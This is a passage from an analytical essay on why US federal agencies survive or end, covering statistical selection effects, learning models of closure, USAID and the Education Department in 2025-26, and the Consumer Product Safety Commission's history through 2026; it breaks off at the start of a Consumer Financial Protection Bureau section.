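At the start, half the agencies are fragile and half are sturdy, so the group's risk is 5.5 percent. After ten years, about 35 percent of the fragile agencies remain (0.9^10), compared with about 90 percent of the sturdy ones (0.99^10). Fragile agencies then make up 28 percent of the survivors.

| Years since founding | Fragile agencies left | Sturdy agencies left | Group's risk in the next year |
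|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 17.4 | 45.2 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 6.1 | 40.9 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 0.7 | 33.4 | 1.2% |

A fragile agency that reaches age 20 still has a 10 percent chance of ending in the following year, although a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that agencies gain protection as they age.

Statisticians call this effect selection. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates it with former prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may be constant. The rate would still fall if some had reformed and others had not, because those who had not would leave the count as they returned to prison.

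Risk in the example also falls by about as much as Carpenter and Lewis estimated. The group's risk in year five is 4.7 percent, a little more than twice its risk after twenty years. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that an agency's odds of ending in year five were nearly twice those of an agency older than 20. Selection could therefore account for their whole result if real agencies differ as much as those in the example.

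They may not differ this much. If the two yearly risks were 8 percent and 3 percent, the group's risk would still start at 5.5 percent but would fall only to 4.3 percent after twenty years. Carpenter and Lewis also controlled for some differences, such as whether an agency had a founding statute. Selection could explain the remaining decline only if agencies differed a great deal in ways that Carpenter and Lewis did not measure, such as how controversial an agency's work is. That is plausible, since a weather bureau and a gun regulator can both have founding statutes.

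Selection can also make risk rise and then fall, as Vaupel and Yashin show with divorce rates. Suppose half of the agencies can never be closed, while the risk for the other half starts at 2 percent in the first year and rises by two percentage points a year as their founders leave office. The average risk among surviving agencies climbs from 1 percent in the first year to 5.7 percent in years eight and nine because the vulnerable agencies are becoming riskier. It then falls to 2.6 percent by year 15 because few vulnerable agencies are left. The American agency studies also found a peak in the first decade, but in this example the peak occurs without any agency gaining defenders or becoming safer.

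Federal loan programs follow a similar curve. In his course notes *Duration models*, the political scientist Kevin Corder reports that their risk of termination rises until they are about ten years old and then falls to almost zero. He concludes that old programs are unlikely to end, which is right as a forecast but doesn't explain why. His sample includes every loan program that existed in 1974, and the older ones had already outlived others that started at the same time.

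More agencies or better curve fitting would not fully solve this problem. An agency normally ends only once, and Rodríguez explains in *A Frailty Shiny App* that data with a single failure per subject cannot separate a true effect of time from hidden differences between subjects. Researchers need other information, such as a measure of the agency's support that changes from year to year.

### What politicians learn from rare failures

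In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it will be. The agency may fail at its task, as when a dam collapses soon after passing inspection, or do something the politician did not want, which they call a defection. The politician learns about the agency mostly from bad news, because the press and the public rarely report that an agency did its job.

Bad news arrives at random, at an average rate that differs between agencies. If an agency fails *r* times a year on average, the probability of exactly *k* failures in *t* years follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events:

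probability of *k* failures = e^(−*rt*) × (*rt*)^*k* / *k*!

Suppose a bad agency fails once every five years on average and a good one once every twenty. A bad agency then has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first five years without a failure, and a good one has a 78 percent chance. A politician who initially thought the two kinds were equally likely would put the chance that the agency was bad at 32 percent after five years without a failure and 18 percent after ten. If the agency had failed once in its first five years, the politician would put that chance at 65 percent.

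The model turns this learning into a running score. Let *Z*(*t*) be the total cost of the agency's failures and defections up to age *t*, and let *λ* be the cost that an average agency imposes each year. If the score starts at zero, it is

*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − *λt*

Each quiet year lowers the score by *λ*, and each failure raises it by whatever the failure cost. The politician closes the agency the first time the score passes a threshold:

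*g* = *a* / [*p*(*λp* − *a*)] + *C*

Here *C* is the cost of closing the agency, *a* is the combined yearly rate of its failures and defections, and *p* is larger when each loss tends to be smaller. The fraction before *C* is the value of waiting. Closing an agency is nearly impossible to undo, so a politician who is unsure does better to tolerate some extra losses while learning more, and to close the agency only when the losses exceed *C* by enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting. The formula is an idealization because it uses the agency's true rate *a*, which the politician is supposed to be still learning.

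Suppose that an average agency costs its creator 1 unit a year, that closing the imaginary Dam Inspection Office would cost 3 units, and that the value of waiting is 2 units. The threshold is then 5. Two quiet years take the score to −2. In the third year, a dam the office had approved fails, at a cost of 4 units, and the score rises to 1. A worse failure in the fourth year costs 6 units and takes the score to 6, so the politician closes the office. After ten quiet years, the same two failures would have left the score at −2, and the office would have survived.

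Under this process, the risk of closure rises with age and then falls. A new agency has no losses against it, so its risk starts at zero. Bad agencies then build up losses and cross the threshold. Later most of the bad ones are gone, and the good ones have records that only an unusual run of disasters could outweigh. An agency's underlying quality never changes in the model. The risk among surviving agencies falls partly because good records offset later losses and partly because the worst agencies have already closed, so the learning explanation includes some selection.

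Carpenter and Lewis found the hump in closure risk. As the model predicts, they also found that agencies ended less often when closing them was harder, such as under divided government. But other explanations predict that too, because a split between president and Congress makes any closure harder. The model's more distinctive predictions are that closures come soon after visible failures and that the peak comes earlier where results are easy to see. Carpenter and Lewis stated these predictions but did not test them. The British study of executive agencies counts against the learning account, because ministers were no more likely to close agencies that missed their performance targets.

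The model also leaves out the situation that worries most founders, in which an opponent takes power. In the model, the politician who decides the agency's fate is the one who created it, and can only keep it or close it. An opponent who campaigned against the agency from the start has little to learn from its first five years and can cut its staff without closing it. Learning may explain why founders give up on some of their own agencies, but it explains much less of what happens after an opponent takes over.

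Organized groups could even raise the risk in this model. Carpenter and Lewis suggest extending it so that groups report failures to politicians, who would then notice more of the mistakes made by agencies with well-organized constituencies. Insurers who rely on dam certificates, for example, would be among the first to complain about a bad one. An agency that gained attentive users could then be more likely to be closed for a few years, until those users had more to lose from its closure than from its errors.

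### Older programs and lost elections

If defenders accumulate, a hostile majority should do less damage to an old program than to a new one. Berry, Burden and Howell come closest to measuring this in their study of federal domestic programs. They estimate how the yearly risk of a program's death or mutation changes with the congressional seats lost by the party behind it since the program began, and they let this effect vary with the program's age. The coefficient on seat losses is 8.46 for a new program and falls by 0.34 with each year of age.

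The units need checking. If the variable counted percentage points, losing a single point would multiply a new program's risk by e^8.46, or about 4,700, which is impossible. It must be a share between 0 and 1, so that a ten-point loss is 0.10. The effect of a ten-point loss is then

risk multiplier = e^(0.10 × (8.46 − 0.34 × age))

| Program's age | Effect of a ten-point seat loss on the yearly risk of death or mutation |
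|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times |
| 15 | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 1.2 times |
| 25 | No effect |

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that programs become protected slowly. The coefficient halves in about 12.5 years and reaches zero at nearly 25. A program that meets its first hostile Congress at age four has lost only about a sixth of its initial exposure. This is much slower than the six or seven years in which some of the individual bodies described earlier gained visible support, although a group can start defending a program long before it is able to protect it fully.

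The figures may be unreliable because Berry, Burden and Howell assumed that the effect declines in a straight line. Their formula implies that losing seats makes programs older than 25 years safer, which is surely wrong. Few programs in their data were that old anyway, since the data cover programs created from 1971 onward and end in 2003.

The model of deaths alone has no such term. The decline therefore combines deaths and mutations, so we cannot tell whether older programs were better protected against being closed or only less likely to be merged or transferred.

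In the same study, the effect of a change of president grows with a program's age. We would expect the opposite if defenders protected the program from all opponents. Perhaps defenders work mainly through congressional committees and have little influence on a president. But it would be odd to count the seat-loss result as evidence of defenders and ignore the presidential one.

Selection can also make the effect of seat losses fade. Rodríguez shows this with two groups, one with twice the risk of the other. When individuals within each group also differ in hidden ways, the gap between the groups' average risks shrinks over time because the fragile members of the riskier group disappear fastest.

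The 100 agencies from the selection example show how large this distortion can be. Suppose a second set of 100 faces a permanently hostile Congress that doubles every agency's risk, to 20 percent for the fragile ones and 2 percent for the sturdy ones. At birth, the second set's risk is 11 percent, twice the first set's 5.5 percent. After ten years it is 4.1 percent, against 3.5 percent for the first set, so hostility appears to raise the risk by only about a sixth, even though it still doubles the risk of every agency that remains. Real majorities come and go, so the distortion in real data would be smaller, but it would be in the same direction as the decline that Berry, Burden and Howell found.

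The seat-loss result is therefore consistent with defenders forming over about 25 years. It is also consistent with no defenders forming at all.

### USAID and the Department of Education

The main American studies use data that end in 1997 and 2003. Since then, the second Trump administration has shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, and taken apart much of the Department of Education. Both agencies were far past the ages at which the studies found the highest risk.

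The State Department set up USAID in November 1961 under an executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wrote it into law as an independent body in 1998 and gave President Clinton temporary authority to reorganize it. He kept it independent, and the authority expired in 1999. Since then, abolishing USAID or merging it into another department has required Congress to act. Devex's *Trump administration reveals its plans to Congress to 'abolish' USAID* reports that in March 2025 the Trump administration told Congress it would propose a law to do this.

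USAID shut down in mid-2025, when it was 63 years old. A year later, its former head, Samantha Power, was publicly mourning it (Tanis 2026, *Former USAID head grieves its closure while hoping for its future*). The administration ended about 83 percent of the agency's awards and nearly all of its 10,000 jobs, and the State Department took on only about 700 of the staff. As many as 280,000 contract workers also lost their jobs, so many of the people with the most to lose were out of work before they could organize. The agency's legal structure still exists, and several lawsuits over the closure are unresolved (Kenny and Collinson 2026, *U.S. Foreign Assistance*).

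Foreign aid lasted better than the agency. Congress canceled $7.9 billion of it in July 2025 but later approved money for a program with much of its former scale and breadth. But new spending commitments fell from $48.8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $26.5 billion in 2025. *Huge grab of power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that officials largely refused to follow Congress's orders on how to spend aid money. Aid's supporters could still win money in Congress, but they could not make the administration spend it or save the agency that used to spend it.

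The Department of Education opened in 1980, and President Reagan asked Congress to abolish it soon afterward. It survived his presidency and two later changes from a Democratic to a Republican president. In 2025 it lost about 1,700 employees, almost half its workforce, according to Brookings' *FAQs checking in on the Department of Education*. A federal court temporarily blocked the reorganization, but the Supreme Court let it proceed.

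The department then began transferring its work, and by June 16, 2026, it had signed 14 agreements that moved at least 148 programs to six other departments (Lieberman (2026)). The agreements announced that day sent special education to the Department of Health and Human Services and civil rights enforcement to the Justice Department (Miranda (2026)). Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service concluded in *Department of Education Interagency Agreements* that neither of the secretary's powers to reorganize the department allows her to transfer her legal duties outside it. The department maintains that it still performs those duties itself.

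Congress gave the department's programs level funding for 2026. According to Education Week (2026), members of both parties on the appropriations committees expressed concern about the transfers and required briefings twice a month, but the law did not reverse the agreements or prevent new ones. The department was still open in November 2026, when Klein (2026) reported in *An Architect of the Ed. Dept.'s Dismantling Will Leave the Agency* that one of the officials who had planned its breakup was leaving.

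Under all four explanations, both agencies would have seemed fairly safe. They'd had decades to gain defenders, they had outlived weaker agencies, politicians knew their records well, and they had survived several hostile presidents. The two cases therefore give little reason to prefer one explanation over another. They are more useful for showing the limits of the data that all four are meant to explain.

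Under Carpenter and Lewis's rule for counting deaths, the Department of Education would count as a survivor today. So would USAID, for as long as it was listed in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory they relied on. The old estimates describe formal endings, which for agencies like these require an act of Congress. A president who can remove the staff and move the work without asking Congress faces a much smaller obstacle. This is similar to a sharp fall in *C* in the learning model, which lowers the threshold for old and young agencies alike.

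Hollowing out an agency may become harder again if courts set firmer limits in cases such as those over the consumer finance bureau. It is also easier to reverse than abolition, though reversing it still takes effort. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Washington Examiner that the next Democratic president would have to spend a lot of time and energy canceling the Education Department's agreements and moving people back.

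Two famous cases are also too few to show whether age has stopped protecting agencies. If 100 old agencies each have a 1 percent yearly risk, we should expect about one to end every year. Testing whether the pattern has changed would require listing every federal agency that existed in January 2025, recording its age, and counting how many in each age group lost, say, half their staff within two years. Young agencies may have fared even worse than old ones. Until somebody does this, the older studies remain a reasonable guide to how often Congress formally ends agencies at different ages, but a poor guide to what a determined president can do to them.

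### Data that would show defenders directly

Measuring interest-group support for every agency in every year might have taken Carpenter and Lewis thousands of separate observations.

A smaller study could sample agencies in the year before each major change of party control. A hundred agencies at each of five such moments would need 500 observations. For each agency, researchers could record:

- how many outside organizations received its money or regularly used its work
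- how many of them lobbied for its budget or powers, leaving out those that asked for cuts
- how many had no part in creating it
- what happened to its staff, money and powers over the next four years

American lobbyists have had to file public reports on the issues they work on since the late 1990s, so much of this information exists for recent decades. Researchers have to use measurements from before the attack, since a group that first appears during a budget fight may be there because the agency was already in trouble. If they count only such groups, defenders could seem to make agencies less safe. The sample also has to include agencies that nobody attacked, since opponents may have left some of them alone to avoid a fight.

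If older agencies are safer because they have more defenders, agencies with more defenders should lose less after a hostile turnover than others of the same age. Age should also matter much less once we account for defenders. If it still mattered just as much, selection or learning would become a more likely explanation.

Even this would not rule out that good agencies attract supporters but survive for other reasons. Following the same agency over time would help. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) deals with the same problem among unemployed people, who find work less often the longer they have been looking, partly because the most employable have already found jobs. The paper uses repeated observations of the same job seekers to separate that sorting from the effect of time. An agency closes only once, but Congress votes on its budget every year, so researchers could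 check whether the same agency does better in budget fights after more groups come to depend on it.

The best evidence would come from agencies whose support grew for reasons unrelated to their quality. Suppose a lawsuit delays a new program's first grants by four years, while a similar program starts paying on time. If both face the same hostile Congress when they are five years old, the delayed program has had one year to gain defenders and the other has had five. A few dozen such pairs would be better evidence of how quickly defenders form than another thousand dates on which agencies were created or abolished.

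## The Consumer Product Safety Commission from 1972 to 2026

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set safety rules for household products, ban products and order recalls, so its work costs companies money. It opened in 1973, and in 1981 the Reagan administration asked Congress to abolish it. That fight is a good test of how much support a regulator has after eight years.

### Founding and early critics

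In 1967 Congress set up a temporary commission to study dangerous products in the home. In its final report, the commission estimated that accidents connected with such products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. Supporters of a new law repeated these figures at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1970 and called for an independent agency to enforce it. Until then, separate laws had covered only a few hazards, such as flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors and household poisons (Kelman, *Regulation by the numbers*, 1974).

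President Nixon supported a 1971 bill that would have made the health department responsible for product safety, according to *The End of CPSC as We Know It* (2025), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Congress created an independent commission instead, and Nixon signed the law in October 1972. The five commissioners would serve staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

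The commission had more than 10,000 kinds of products to oversee, and critics soon complained about how little it produced. An article from the Cato Institute contrasts the commission's plan to write 100 standards between 1977 and 1982 with the three it had finished by 1978. Robert Adler, who joined the staff in 1973 and later became acting chairman, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reflections of an Unapologetic Safety Regulator* that the commission had issued about 24 safety rules by 1981. His count probably includes rules written under older laws that Congress had transferred to the commission.

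One of its rules, which required children's sleepwear to resist fire, also backfired. Many manufacturers complied by treating the fabric with a chemical called Tris, but in 1977 the commission banned Tris-treated clothing because the chemical might cause cancer. Companies that had used Tris to follow the fire rule were left with stock they could not sell. Even *Saving a safety agency*, a 1981 Christian Science Monitor editorial supporting the commission, listed the reversal among the commission's mistakes.

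The first talk of closing the agency came under a Democratic president. When Jimmy Carter named Susan King chairman of the five-year-old agency in June 1978, she said that the White House and Congress had both recently examined whether it should exist (CPSC (1978)). In his announcement, *Consumer Product Safety Commission Designation of Susan B. King as Chairman*, Carter stressed that he had personally decided to support a three-year extension, which suggests that some of his advisers had argued against one. The agency's Democratic allies in Congress were also among those with doubts.

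### The attack of 1981

When the extension was about to expire in 1981, Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, while Democrats still held the House. Reagan's presidency would not count as turnover under Carpenter and Lewis's measure, because he and Nixon belonged to the same party. But Reagan had campaigned against regulation, while Nixon had signed the founding law when both parties were competing for the consumer movement's support.

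The commission had already tried to answer its critics by proposing, in December 1980, a method for weighing the costs and benefits of its rules. CPSC's *Commission Initiates Formal Rule For Assessing Costs & Benefits Of Its Regulations* (1981) described the commission as the first federal regulator to prepare such guidelines. A House subcommittee held hearings on the agency's renewal in March 1981, and a Senate subcommittee under Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican, followed in April.

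James Miller, who ran Reagan's task force on regulatory relief, testified for the administration in April and never suggested abolishing the commission. But on May 8, Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, wrote to Kasten, "Our preference would be to abolish the agency entirely," as quoted in The Washington Post's *Reagan Wants to Ax Product Safety Agency* (1981). He argued that the agency's future benefits would probably not exceed its costs and that other agencies could do much of its work. If Congress refused, he wanted to put the commission inside the Commerce Department under a single administrator. He also wanted it to stop regulating products that harm people's health slowly, such as those containing chemicals that may cause cancer.

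People took less predictable sides than one might expect:

- **Business groups** testified in April for sharp cuts in the commission's powers, but few of them wanted it abolished.
- **Richard Simpson**, the commission's first chairman, told reporters that it had done its job and should close.
- **Stuart Statler**, the Republican acting chairman, accused Stockman of failing to appreciate its work. But Statler also wanted to replace the five commissioners with one administrator, and his colleagues disagreed with him.
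- **The National Consumers League and the Consumer Federation of America** lobbied senators to keep the agency independent and fully funded.

On May 12 the Senate Commerce Committee rejected abolition and voted, by a one-vote margin, to extend the agency for two years. The committee's bill would cut the budget by 33 percent, restrict some of the commission's powers and make it work with industry on voluntary standards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Consumer product panel gets a Senate reprieve* (1981). A House subcommittee had already backed a three-year extension.

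Congress then folded the agency's renewal into that year's budget bill. On June 26 Reagan's supporters in the House won a vote, 217 to 211, to replace parts of six sections with text the president had endorsed. Voteview (1981), a database of congressional votes, does not list the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handled the commission, among the committees whose work they replaced, so that committee's plan for renewing the commission probably went to negotiations with the Senate unchanged. Reagan signed the final law on August 13. Two weeks earlier the Senate had unanimously confirmed his choice for chairman, Nancy Steorts, who had told senators that limited resources would force the commission to narrow its work (CPSC's *Nancy Harvey Steorts Confirmed By Senate As New Chairman* (1981)).

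### What the 1981 law changed

The most important change concerned voluntary standards, which are technical specifications that companies can choose to follow. Industry drafts most of them through private standards bodies. Under the 1981 law, the commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if two conditions hold, which LegalFix reproduces from the federal regulations:

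1. The voluntary standard would eliminate the risk of injury or reduce it adequately.
2. Companies are likely to comply with it to a substantial degree.

Suppose a type of electric heater tips over easily and starts fires. If the manufacturers write a standard for a shutoff switch that would prevent most of the fires, and nearly all of them are likely to install the switch, the commission has to leave the matter to them. It can write a binding rule if companies that make half the heaters are likely to ignore the standard. But once it announces that it is considering a rule, it has to help anyone who proposes to develop a voluntary standard instead.

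The law also required the commission to take more steps and make more findings when writing a rule. It restricted what the commission could tell the public about hazards that companies had reported to it. According to notes in the U.S. Code, it repealed several sections of the founding act, including one that let anyone petition for a safety rule and sue if the commission refused. Consumer groups lost a tool that had given them a regular role in the agency's work. The Senate committee had voted against letting Congress veto the commission's rules, but the final law allowed it. The Supreme Court struck down such vetoes two years later in an immigration case.

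Adler calculates that the commission wrote about three rules a year before the 1981 law and about one every four years under the new procedures. He is not a neutral judge, because he voted on such rules as a commissioner and thinks the procedures are far too burdensome. But a later change supports his view. In 2008 Congress let the commission return to simpler procedures for infant products such as cribs, and it issued 25 standards for them in little more than a decade. The 2008 law also ordered the commission to write those standards on a schedule, so the simpler procedures do not explain all of the increase.

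The number of rules can also fall without an equal drop in safety. A critic of the agency, in a chapter reposted as Tablo's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, credits the voluntary approach with early successes on chain saws and hair dryers, but concedes that companies often wrote these standards to head off a federal rule. Voluntary standards may therefore have worked partly because the commission could still threaten to impose a rule.

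The agency's budget also shrank. The table converts each figure to 1981 dollars using consumer prices. It mixes different kinds of budget figures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Budget | In 1981 dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $44 million, expected spending | $44 million | 978 in 1980 |
| 1982 | $33 million, Reagan's request | $31 million | – |
| 1991 | $42 million, the most Congress authorized | $28 million | Under 500 later in the 1990s |
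| 2007 | About $63 million | $28 million | About 400 |

The planned cut from 1981 to 1982 was 25 percent by these figures. Press reports called it 30 percent or a third, perhaps because they compared Reagan's request with the larger budget Carter had proposed for 1982. The commission's budget never recovered in the following 25 years. It rose in cash terms, but after inflation it was over a third smaller in 2007 than in 1981.

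### Who kept it alive

Democratic control of the House was probably the commission's best protection, because abolition needed a majority in both chambers. It was not a guarantee, since conservative Democrats had just helped Reagan narrowly win a budget vote there. But those Democrats had voted to cut spending on other programs, and nobody asked them to abolish a safety agency.

The commission's founding law also had no expiry date. Even when Congress fails to renew an agency's authorization, the agency keeps its legal powers and Congress can still fund it each year. Opponents of the commission therefore had to pass legislation, which its defenders only had to block. The enhanced insurance subsidies did have an expiry date, and they lapsed in 2025 when Congress didn't renew them.

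Republicans had a majority on the Senate committee, so a divided Congress cannot explain its vote. At least one Republican must have voted to keep the agency or missed the vote. The most likely reason is that industry mostly wanted to weaken the agency rather than close it, so senators who wanted to please industry had no need to close it. Key Republicans had also considered merging the commission into the Federal Trade Commission, but they shelved the idea partly because companies protested. Some companies may have preferred a small regulator to one inside a larger and more powerful agency.

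There is much less evidence that companies saved the commission because they wanted one federal rule instead of fifty state rules. Chemical makers made that argument to the Reagan administration in 1982, as Washington Monthly (1982) reports, but they were defending another agency's workplace labeling rule. The best examples involving the commission come from later years, when companies wanted federal rules partly because the 1981 law had produced so few. After that law, several states began regulating products that the federal government had left alone. Because a federal rule can override state law and a voluntary standard does not, toy companies asked Congress to impose a labeling rule that the commission had rejected, and makers of disposable lighters abandoned their own draft standard and pushed for a federal one.

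Committee leaders did more to defend the commission in the House than in the Senate. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that backed a three-year extension, and the full committee's text apparently survived the June vote. He was still sponsoring the commission's renewal in 1986. In the Senate, Kasten and his Republican colleagues allowed the agency to continue but wrote most of the limits on it.

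The consumer groups are the least likely to have decided the outcome, although with a one-vote margin their influence can't be ruled out. They started lobbying late, and they got the independence they asked for but not the money. Their support also predated the commission. The National Consumers League was founded in 1899 and the Consumer Federation of America in 1968, and both had wanted product safety laws before the agency opened. After eight years, the commission had few visible defenders beyond its original supporters.

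This protection did not cover the commission's powers, because weakening the commission suited nearly everyone who had a say. *Washington Monthly* noted in November 1982 that the agency had still banned a type of foam insulation and kept its lawn mower rule over industry's objections. A federal court overturned the insulation ban in 1983.

### The weak decades

The agency's authorization lapsed in 1983, and Congress did not renew it until 1990. The delay came more from disputes over the agency's powers than over its existence. In 1985 the House voted 264 to 146 for an extension bill, but the bill failed because the fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority. Most of the opposition was to a provision on inspecting amusement park rides (Los Angeles Times, *The House : Amusement Park Safety*). In February 1986 the House voted 200 to 189 against holding the agency's budget at $33 million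 (Voteview, 1986).

The renewal finally passed in 1990, with a House vote of 375 to 41, according to Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1990). The law required companies to report products over which they had lost a certain number of lawsuits, and required the commission to monitor whether companies followed the voluntary standards it relied on. The critic on Tablo blames consumer groups for much of this. He says the Consumer Federation of America and the Public Interest Research Group persuaded congressional committees to order rules that the commissioners did not want, including standards for bicycle helmets and a ban on lawn darts. If he is right, the agency's allies had learned to go through Congress when its leaders disagreed with them by the time it was 17 years old.

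Consumer groups could also sometimes stop a nominee. In 2001 President George W. Bush chose Mary Sheila Gall, a sitting commissioner, as chairman. Senators noted at her hearing that national consumer organizations opposed her, and the Commerce Committee rejected her by one vote. Democrats had taken control of the Senate two months earlier, so the groups again had friendly committee leaders.

Some of these defenders came from the agency itself. David Pittle, one of the first five commissioners, became technical director of Consumers Union, the country's largest product testing organization, and spoke for it at a Senate hearing on the commission's renewal (Pittle (2003)). Adler sat on Consumers Union's board for 20 years. Former officials know how an agency works and notice quiet changes to its rules. But there are few of them, and legislators don't lose elections for displeasing them.

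Parents were a much larger potential constituency, but most did not know what the commission did for them. Adler calls this the "Great Safety Paradox." A parent puts a baby in a crib whose slats are too close together for the baby to slip through, and nothing happens. Parents neither see this benefit nor trace it to a government agency, so it fails both of Arnold's conditions, and more years of successful work would not have changed that.

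### The toy recalls and the 2008 reform

In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China and coated with lead paint. Unusually, parents could see a hazard and knew which agency was supposed to prevent it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* (2008), public alarm led Congress to consider major changes to the 1972 law.

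The House passed the reform by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3 (Voteview's House and Senate records). The law set strict limits on lead in children's products, required independent testing and gave the commission stronger powers over recalls and imports. The toy makers' trade association had called for mandatory federal testing in 2007, because companies needed parents to trust toys again before Christmas. Nancy Nord, the commission's acting chairman, was one of the few prominent people who objected. She opposed parts of the Senate bill that would have increased her agency's powers.

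The timing suggests that the scandal did more for the commission than 35 years of gradual growth. Staff numbers had kept falling until the recalls. Consumer groups had supported the commission throughout, including by backing a plan to raise its budget by 10 percent a year (CPSC), but had achieved little. In 2007 it became dangerous for politicians to vote against these groups, though the groups themselves had not suddenly become stronger.

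Still, the groups probably influenced the reform that followed the scandal. They had spent years criticizing slow recalls and weak penalties, so legislators in a hurry had proposals to choose from. Without organized groups, the scandal might have led only to a few hearings. The reform left most of the 1981 procedures in place and restored simple rulemaking only for infant products, where public anger was greatest.

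Seven years later, after years of work by its engineers, the commission was close to adopting a rule to stop off-road vehicles from rolling over. Manufacturers persuaded Congress to block it, with help from a law firm that specialized in fighting the commission's rules (The American Prospect, 2019). The near-unanimous majority that had formed around children's toys in 2008 did not carry over to vehicles that mostly injured teenagers and adults.

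### The firings and the plan to close it

In April 2025 a leaked budget document showed that the Trump administration wanted to abolish the commission and move its work to the health department, much as the 1971 bill had proposed. In May the president fired its three Democratic members, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. In June the commission, now under acting chairman Peter Feldman, endorsed the plan in its 2026 budget request to Congress, which would have to pass a law to make the transfer. An assistant secretary would replace the commissioners, and funding would fall by 10.5 percent and staff by 14 percent, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts* (2025).

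In June 2025, a federal judge in Maryland reinstated the three commissioners Trump had fired, and they returned to work for a few weeks. In July, the Supreme Court granted the administration's emergency request to remove them again while the case continued. The Court relied on its May order letting Trump keep members of two labor boards out of office. A Republican commissioner left in August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only member of a commission that Congress designed for five.

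On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of such commissions from dismissal at will. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). The justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve (Viviani's *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies* (2026)). On September 22, a federal appeals court applied the ruling to the product safety commission and upheld the three firings (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)).

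The commission still existed in the autumn of 2026, but it had lost one of the main protections Congress had given it. The law still gives members seven-year terms and limits how many can come from one party, but a president can now fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Lewis found that agencies with fixed terms and party-balance rules lasted longer, but his data came from decades when presidents could not easily do this, so his estimates are now a poor guide to how much those rules help.

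The commission's most visible defenders in 2025 were the same kinds of groups as in 1981, and some were the same groups. The National Consumers League publicized a letter, signed by 158 advocates, opposing the transfer. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* and a statement from the Consumer Federation of America opposed the budget request. Adler and Pittle, who had started working at the agency more than 50 years earlier, warned in *Trump's war on the CPSC is the most dangerous yet* that nobody would be able to rebuild the agency once the health department had absorbed it.

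A bigger change was that the agency's leaders became less free to defend it. In 1981 Statler, a Republican, could publicly attack a Republican budget director's plan because Reagan had no legal power to fire him for it. Feldman may well have agreed with the plan he sent to Congress in 2025, but an acting chairman who disagrees with such a plan can now lose the job for saying so.

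## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2010 to 2026

The Consumer Product Safety Commission was the model for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In a 2007 article, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, wrote that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, yet a family could easily get a mortgage that gave them the same chance of losing their home. She proposed a similar commission to protect borrowers from unsafe loans.

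In response to the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later with powers that seven agencies had previously shared, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors. It writes rules for products such as mortgages and payday loans, examines lenders, sues companies that break the law and forwards customers' complaints.

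### Money from the Federal Reserve

The founders gave the bureau more structural protection than almost any other regulator. It had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Its founding law had no expiry date. Its most unusual protection was its funding. Each year the director decides how much the bureau needs and asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to transfer it. The Fed has to pay, up to a limit:

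funding cap = 12% × the Fed's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted each year for labor costs

Those expenses were about $5 billion, so the cap started near $600 million. By 2025 it had grown to about $820 million.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed because Congress left it out of one annual spending bill. Opponents can't close the bureau this way, because its money isn't in the annual bills. They have to pass a law that changes its funding formula.

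The bureau receives this money only if its director requests it, so the funding formula protects the bureau from Congress much better than from its own director.

The table lists the main attacks, with the bureau's age counted from the founding law and rounded to the nearest year.

| Date | Age | Weapon | Main defenders | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2013 | 1 to 3 | Senate Republicans block any director | President Obama, Senate Democrats | Democrats threaten to change Senate rules |
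| June 2017 | 7 | House bill to strip most of its powers | Senate Democrats, consumer groups | Bill needs 60 Senate votes |
| October 2017 | 7 | Repeal of its arbitration rule | Democrats, consumer groups, two Republican senators | Vice president breaks a tie |
| 2017 to 2018 | 7 to 8 | Hostile acting director | Deputy director, a small credit union | Courts leave him in place |
| June 2020 | 10 | Lawsuit over the director's job protection | House Democrats, a court-appointed lawyer | Supreme Court ends the protection, keeps the bureau |
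| May 2024 | 14 | Lawsuit over its funding | Biden administration, Democratic states | Supreme Court upholds the funding |
| 2025 to 2026 | 15 to 16 | Stop-work orders and mass layoffs | Staff union, nonprofits | Injunction |
| July 2025 | 15 | Lower funding cap | Democrats | Republican budget law |
| 2025 to 2026 | 15 to 16 | Refusal to request money | Staff union, nonprofits, states | Three federal judges |

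### The fight over a director, 2011 to 2013

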